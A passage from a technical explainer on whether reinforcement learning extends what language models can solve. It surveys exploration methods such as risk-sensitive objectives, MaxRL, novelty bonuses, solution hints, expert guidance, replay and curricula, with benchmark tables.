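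The distinction matters because more samples can eventually overcome poor coverage but may leave the model stuck in a true local optimum. The success of distillation is consistent with either explanation, since distillation gives the model good examples and also moves its weights to a different starting point. It does show that the result of reinforcement learning depends heavily on where training begins.

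### The evidence in late 2026

Recent experiments still find that base models often catch up with trained ones when given enough attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school-level maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's most likely response got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. It already had an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt on these problems, so they were not very hard for it, and the result is little evidence about problems at the edge of its ability.

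Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They also built a hybrid of the base and trained models. When the two models' most likely next tokens differ, the hybrid uses the trained model's choice, and otherwise it samples from the base model. The trained model supplies only about 4% of the tokens.

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
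| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, hybrid | 27.2% | 51.7% | 72.5% |

The base models again caught up with the trained models by 256 attempts, but the hybrids solved more problems than either model alone. For the smaller model, the hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Lucky AIME answers also remain a problem, because random guessing would solve about 23% of problems in 256 attempts, and a hybrid with more varied answers would get more of them right by luck than the trained model.

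The hybrid's success in a single attempt is harder to attribute to luck. In a separate run with 16 attempts per problem, the hybrid recovered about 90% of the smaller model's gain from training. Making the base model begin every response with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. When Zhang and colleagues also replaced the trained model's later choices with the base model's most likely tokens, accuracy was 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the full hybrid. The hybrid's gain therefore came partly from the trained model's specific later choices, not only from the opening word and reduced randomness.

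These results suggest that the base model can carry out most of the solution but often makes the wrong choice at a few important points. Reinforcement learning improves those choices but also makes the model's responses less varied. This loss of variety can hide the improvement when researchers compare the models at large k. Zhang and colleagues caution that the hybrid does not show that training created reasoning the base model could never produce.

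As of October 2026, the larger measured effect of reinforcement learning on most maths benchmarks with short answers is still that it makes a model more reliable at problems its base model could already sometimes solve. ProRL's lasting lead on a few puzzles, and the way success rates multiply across the steps of a long task, suggest that training can also reach solutions the base model almost never samples. The experiments do not show that ordinary training does this regularly.

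High scores from the newest commercial models do not alone show whether reinforcement learning extended what those models can solve. If a finished model solves 90% of a difficult benchmark, its base model might have solved the same problems once in 200 attempts or once in a billion. The score may also partly reflect better pretraining data or training on a stronger model's solutions.

To separate these possibilities, developers would have to publish the base model's success rate on each problem, using the same tools and response length as the trained model and enough attempts to detect rare successes. They would also need to report scores from just before reinforcement learning, since supervised training often comes first. If the base model never solves a problem, the number of attempts sets an upper limit on its success rate. For example, zero successes in 10,000 independent attempts would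 put the rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence.

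## Methods that help a model find answers it rarely samples

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, training on it by drawing more samples takes a lot of compute. Researchers have proposed many alternatives. Some give rare successes more weight or reward unusual attempts, while others give the model part of a solution or an easier problem to start from.

### Making rare successes count for more

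Ordinary training maximises the average reward, and the quickest way to raise an average is often to improve responses that are already common. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average for each prompt with

(1/β) · log E[ exp(β · r(x, y)) ]

When β is close to zero, the new objective is close to the average reward, and as β grows it approaches the highest reward available. A policy that earns 1 in 10% of attempts and 0 otherwise has an average reward of 0.1, but with β = 8 it scores about 0.71. A policy that always earns 0.5 scores 0.5 for any β, so at β = 8 the new objective ranks it below the first policy.

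This can reverse the direction of an update. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, an ordinary gradient step lowered the best response's probability from 1% to 0.98%. With β = 4, the three logits change by +0.0161, +0.0018 and −0.0179, and the best response's probability rises to about 1.02%. Jiang and colleagues prove that in a bandit, a large enough β makes the best response more likely after one exact gradient step.

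Jiang and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a bandit with 100 actions. The rewards form two peaks, one of height 1.0 and one of height 0.6, and the policy starts out concentrated on the lower peak. Ordinary training stays at 0.6, while training with β of 4 or more reaches 1.0. They describe the lower peak as a local optimum. But if every action has its own logit, as in their proofs, the earlier softmax result rules out a true local optimum, so the flat curve is a very long plateau.

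Raising β beyond some point only slows training down. Once the exponential makes the best response account for almost the whole average, a larger β can barely increase its share, but the formula still divides the update by β.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the method has no correct answer to reinforce until a sample succeeds. When training language models, Jiang and colleagues discarded prompts on which every sample failed. The change seems useful on the remaining prompts. Across six maths benchmarks, their version of GRPO consistently improved pass@k, and accuracy in one attempt stayed the same or rose.

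*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar method, MaxRL, from supervised learning. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, supervised training would maximise log p, which expands as

log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ]

The quantity (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k samples all fail, or 1 − pass@k. Maximising log p therefore means improving pass@k for every k, with a weight of 1/k. Keeping only the first term of the series leaves p − 1, which has the same gradient as expected reward. In this sense, ordinary reinforcement learning is a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood. MaxRL keeps the first T terms.

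The objective determines how much each prompt contributes to an update. Each objective below follows the gradient of p, multiplied by a weight that depends on p. The GRPO column assumes large groups of samples, and the MaxRL column uses T = 16.

| Success rate p | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

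GRPO weights prompts the model almost always solves as heavily as prompts it almost never solves. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this may contribute to the loss of variety described in the previous section.

MaxRL requires only a small change to the code for REINFORCE. REINFORCE adds up the gradients from successful samples and divides by the total number of samples, while MaxRL divides by the number of successes. As a result, MaxRL's updates shrink much less when successes are rare. Drawing more samples improves REINFORCE's estimate of the same gradient, but in MaxRL it adds terms to the objective.

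An image-classification experiment compared MaxRL and REINFORCE with exact maximum likelihood, which for this task is ordinary supervised training. The network received a reward of 1 for naming the right class and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE made no real progress from its low initial success rate even with very many samples per image, but MaxRL came close to supervised training when given enough samples. On a million computer-generated mazes, MaxRL with four samples per maze outperformed RLOO with 128. RLOO is a variant of REINFORCE that uses the average reward of the other samples as its baseline.

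After training on about 50,000 maths problems, two small Qwen3 models had better pass@k than both their base models and their GRPO-trained versions in seven of eight comparisons. Part of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come from the usual objective rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

However, MaxRL's weight can't exceed T, which is roughly the number of samples per prompt. At a success rate of one in a million, maximum likelihood would multiply the gradient by a million, but MaxRL with 16 samples multiplies it by at most 16. MaxRL also makes no update when all 16 samples fail, which happens in all but one of every 62,500 groups. The maze experiment avoided this problem with a short supervised phase that ensured some early successes.

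*POPE* tested objectives of this family on much harder maths problems, each of which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. Training directly on pass@k solved fewer of them than ordinary training did, and larger values of k made the result worse. If p, the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is zero, then pass@k is zero for every k. When the model does succeed, the pass@k objective preserves variety by narrowing the reward gap between right and wrong responses, which weakens an already scarce training signal.

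### Rewards for novelty

A bonus for unusual attempts gives the model something to learn from before its first success. In a small environment, the learner can count its visits to each state and receive a bonus such as 1/√n on the nth visit. Almost every long response from a language model is new, so counting exact repeats would give nearly all of them the same bonus. The trainer instead has to decide which responses count as the same, for example those with the same final answer or similar internal representations (the numbers that a network computes as it reads a text).

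Counting final answers has a weakness in maths. On AIME, a bonus for rare answers could lead the model to try all 1,000 possible numbers. The reward for the correct one would then reinforce whatever reasoning came before it, even if that reasoning was unsound. Programs and proofs don't have this problem, but they also have no short list of possible answers to count.

Rewarding novel responses can help a great deal if the trainer groups responses by method. Suppose there are ten methods for a problem, and the model uses the only workable one in one of every 10,000 attempts. That method succeeds one time in 20, so the model solves the problem once in 200,000 attempts. A bonus that makes all ten methods equally common raises the success rate to one in 200, while a bonus that only varies the wording leaves it near one in 200,000. If the workable method succeeds only once in a billion tries, using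 it more often makes little practical difference.

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, measure how responses differ by what the model would learn from each. For each token in a response, their method, G2RL, takes the chosen token's output vector and subtracts the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities. Averaging these differences over the response gives a direction that summarises how training on it would change the model. G2RL then compares directions within a group of samples and gives the most weight to comparisons with high-reward responses.

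If a response's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with a single reference response, its novelty score is √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.31. At a similarity of 0.1, the score is about 0.99. A correct response with a high score earns extra reward, so a second way of solving the problem earns more than a rewording of the first.

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 7,500 maths problems and tested it on AIME 2025. One of the methods they compared, EVOL-RL, uses a separate model to measure novelty by meaning.

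| Training method | 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10.0% | 32.5% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 16.1% | 41.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 17.5% | 39.8% |
| G2RL | 20.1% | 45.0% |

G2RL's lead over the entropy bonus at 16 attempts is about one problem out of 30, so the ranking of the three exploration methods is uncertain. All three did clearly better than plain GRPO. In *POPE*, adding an entropy bonus led to hardly any additional solved problems, but the training problems were very different. A bonus can keep several working methods in use on problems the model sometimes solves, but this doesn't help on problems where it has no working method.

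G2RL isn't designed for a model that always fails. It penalises unusual wrong responses more heavily, on the grounds that a mistake resembling a correct solution may be a near miss. When every response in a group is wrong, there are no correct ones to resemble, and the formula gives the lightest penalty to the response most like the other failures. Unless the trainer leaves such groups out, the method would discourage novelty.

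Random variety may find fewer good answers than plain sampling. *Experience is the Best Teacher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared sampling strategies on 500 medical questions, with the same number of attempts for each. Branching at the tokens where the model was least certain produced fewer acceptable answers than plain sampling. A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at each branch, and most departures from its usual text don't lead to a good answer. Showing the model a failed answer and the criteria that answer had not met worked better.

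### Partial solutions

Giving the model the beginning of a solution can greatly shorten the search. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the 20-step task about once in a million attempts. If someone supplies the first ten steps, it finishes about once in 1,024 attempts, which is frequent enough for training. If training then raises its reliability on each of the last ten steps to 99%, the model succeeds from the beginning about once in 1,130 attempts. Finding one success at each stage takes about 2,000 attempts in total, instead of a million, because the attempts needed for the two halves are added rather than multiplied.

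The same effect removed the local optimum in Bhandari and Russo's chain, where some runs started near the goal. For text, it also assumes that the model can reach, by itself, a position similar enough to the supplied one for its new skill to apply.

*POPE* applies the idea to the problems its base model had failed 128 times. For each problem, the researchers look for the shortest beginning of a human-written solution from which the base model succeeds at least once, and use it as a hint. They then train on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. The model learns only from its own continuations, not from the text of the hint.

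Models trained with the method solved 10% more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts than models given standard training. On recent competition problems, the trained model scored up to 58% in one attempt and 83% in 16, while the base model scored 48% and 77%. Supervised training on the human solutions before reinforcement learning worked poorly by comparison. Long training led the model to memorise the solutions, while stopping early left it unable to write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions. Supervised training had worked well as a first step for Razin and colleagues' small models, so its value evidently depends on whether the examples suit the model.

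Practice with a hint helps the model even when the hint is gone, although the model would hardly ever write the hint's exact words itself. The researchers propose that this happens because reasoning models often restate earlier steps, check them and go back, which takes them through positions they could also have reached unaided. To test this, they told the model to continue from the hint without repeating or rephrasing any of it. The model then solved more problems with the hint but fewer without it.

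A model that depends on the hint therefore does not gain the ability that training was meant to produce. In an extreme case, the hint contains an idea that the model would have on its own only once in a billion attempts. Practice might raise its success rate with the hint from 1% to 99%, which would make the training reward look excellent, but without the hint the rate would rise only from one in 100 billion to about one in a billion.

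### Expert help and replay

A stronger model can help at selected points instead of supplying the beginning of a solution. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents MENTOR, a method that draws each token from a mixture of the learner's and the expert's probabilities. The expert's share of the mixture increases with the learner's uncertainty. If the learner gives a crucial token a probability of 0.001 and the expert gives it 0.8, an even mixture produces it about 40% of the time. The influence of these guided samples fades as training proceeds.

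The table gives average scores for MENTOR, LUFFY and QuestA over nine benchmarks in maths and other subjects. LUFFY adds complete expert solutions to the training samples, while QuestA provides the first half of a solution as a hint.

| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20.6 | 31.0 | 42.8 |
| LUFFY | 21.5 | 31.1 | 42.8 |
| QuestA | 19.0 | 31.8 | 44.1 |
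| MENTOR | 23.8 | 35.3 | 46.7 |

The Llama model did worse with half a solution than with no help. Jiang, Han and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't finish the second half and that the hint disrupts the model's own attempts. This fits the arithmetic for partial solutions, since a hint is useful only if the model can find the rest within its search budget.

When the learner is confident but wrong, MENTOR gives the expert little influence over the token that needs correcting, because the learner's uncertainty is low. The method also requires an expert that has the same token vocabulary as the learner and can already solve the problem, so it cannot help with problems that no available model can solve.

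Training without an expert can still reuse the model's own best attempts. Dou, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Improving RL Exploration for LLM Reasoning through Retrospective Replay* that a weak model sometimes has the right idea but makes a mistake in carrying it out. Because the attempt fails, training makes the model less likely to try the idea again, and by the time it could carry the idea out, it no longer tries. Their method stores the partial solutions that a reward-predicting network rates as most promising, and lets the model continue from them later in training.

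On a set of programming problems, ordinary PPO solved 31.7%, and a replay method that stores both the model's own attempts and the beginnings of reference solutions solved 35.2%. Replaying only the model's own attempts solved 34.2%, so most of the gain did not need the reference solutions. On the hardest tier, however, most of the gain came from adding the reference solutions. PPO solved 5.0% of those problems, replay of the model's own attempts 5.7%, and the full method 7.9%.

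Replay can't recover an idea the model never had, and a stored attempt may already contain the mistake that makes it fail. The network that chooses the attempts is also unreliable early in training, when the model has had few successes, so Dou and colleagues begin storing attempts only after the network's predictions have settled.

A model can also learn from its failed answers through written feedback. In HeRL, a method that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested on medical questions, a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria. The program shows the model the best failed answers with the criteria they missed, and the model revises them. The best revision joins the training samples. When a question is marked only right or wrong, the model has much less to work with, because the mark doesn't indicate what to change.

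### From easier problems to harder ones

For a curriculum to work, each stage must raise the model's success rate on the next stage enough that sampling is likely to find a correct answer. If the trainer can draw n samples at the next stage, a success rate of 3/n gives about a 95% chance of at least one success. For 1,000 samples, that rate is about 0.3%.

Suppose a problem requires six skills, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of guessing its way through each one it hasn't learned. If it has learned none of them, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If a curriculum introduces one skill at a time, the model needs about ten attempts for the first success at each stage, or 60 in all. Each skill must become reliable before the next stage begins. If the first five each work only half the time, the final stage takes about 320 attempts instead of ten. These figures also hold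 only if easy problems teach the skills that hard problems require.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a task with adjustable difficulty. The model reads a list of connections in a star-shaped graph, which has several branches running out from a centre, and must write the path from the centre to a given tip. On the hard version, with ten branches of ten points each, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded during training, so it learned nothing from plain reinforcement learning.

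Three methods intended for scarce rewards failed too. VinePPO continues each partial solution several times and rewards steps that improve the results, but when every continuation fails, no step looks better than any other. The second method uses a different model, called the prover, to estimate progress. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that could already solve 65% or 85% of the hard problems. These provers supplied useful-looking step rewards more than half the time, yet the learner began repeating characters and still solved nothing. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers' behaviour was too different from the learner's. The third method trains for at least one success among several samples, and its updates became unstable when almost every sample failed.

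All of these methods worked on a star with three branches of three points, where the base model succeeded about 20% of the time. So their failures on the hard version came from the lack of successful attempts, not from a general flaw in the methods or their code.

The model did learn to solve the hard problems with an ordinary variant of GRPO when an equal number of medium problems, with five branches of five points, were added to its training. One of the provers, trained only on medium problems, solved about 65% of the hard ones.

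Other easy problems did not help. When the easy problems had two branches of five points, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which fails when there are ten branches. When they had five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list. In both cases the training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. Training on a mix of all the available difficulties worked again, so a trainer may not need to know in advance which problems will lead the model to a useful method.

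*POPE* found the opposite for maths. Adding 256 easier problems to a training set of 256 hard ones sped up progress at first, but the model ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on those alone. Adding even easier problems made the result worse. The paper attributes this to ray interference, in which training improves what already earns reward at the expense of everything else. This is plausible because, by the formula for the one-weight example, a problem with a 30% success rate produces a gradient on the shared weights about 210 times as large as one with a 0.1% success rate.

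The two results are compatible if success depends on the problems sharing a method. Every star problem can be solved by the same method of following one branch to its end, then going back to try another. A model that follows branches without error would already solve a ten-branch problem one time in ten by choosing a branch at random. Maths competition problems have much less in common. In a small two-problem test, an unrelated easy problem held back progress on the hard one far more than a closely related problem did. Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether their result extends to maths or programming.

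### Which methods count as exploration?

Risk-seeking objectives, MaxRL, novelty bonuses and replay of the model's own attempts are fair tests of the popular claim because they use only the model's samples and the reward. They have widened the range of problems that models solve, mostly where the base model already succeeded occasionally. In experiments where the success rate began at or near zero, entropy bonuses and pass@k objectives did no better than plain training. Those experiments used models with 1.5 billion and 4 billion weights, and the star-graph runs lasted at most a day or 1,000 updates, so a much larger budget might have produced first successes where these runs did not.

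Human solutions and expert models replace part of the model's own search. If a model learns from them to solve a problem unaided, that supports premise 1, as distillation did, but it is not evidence that the model would have found the solution by itself. HeRL is a less clear case, because the model writes every revision itself but is given criteria that show what is missing.

Among the methods that got a model past zero reward, curricula best support the claim. The trainer supplied only problems and a way to check the answers, and the model found every solution itself. But this worked only because someone had included easier problems that taught the model the right procedure.
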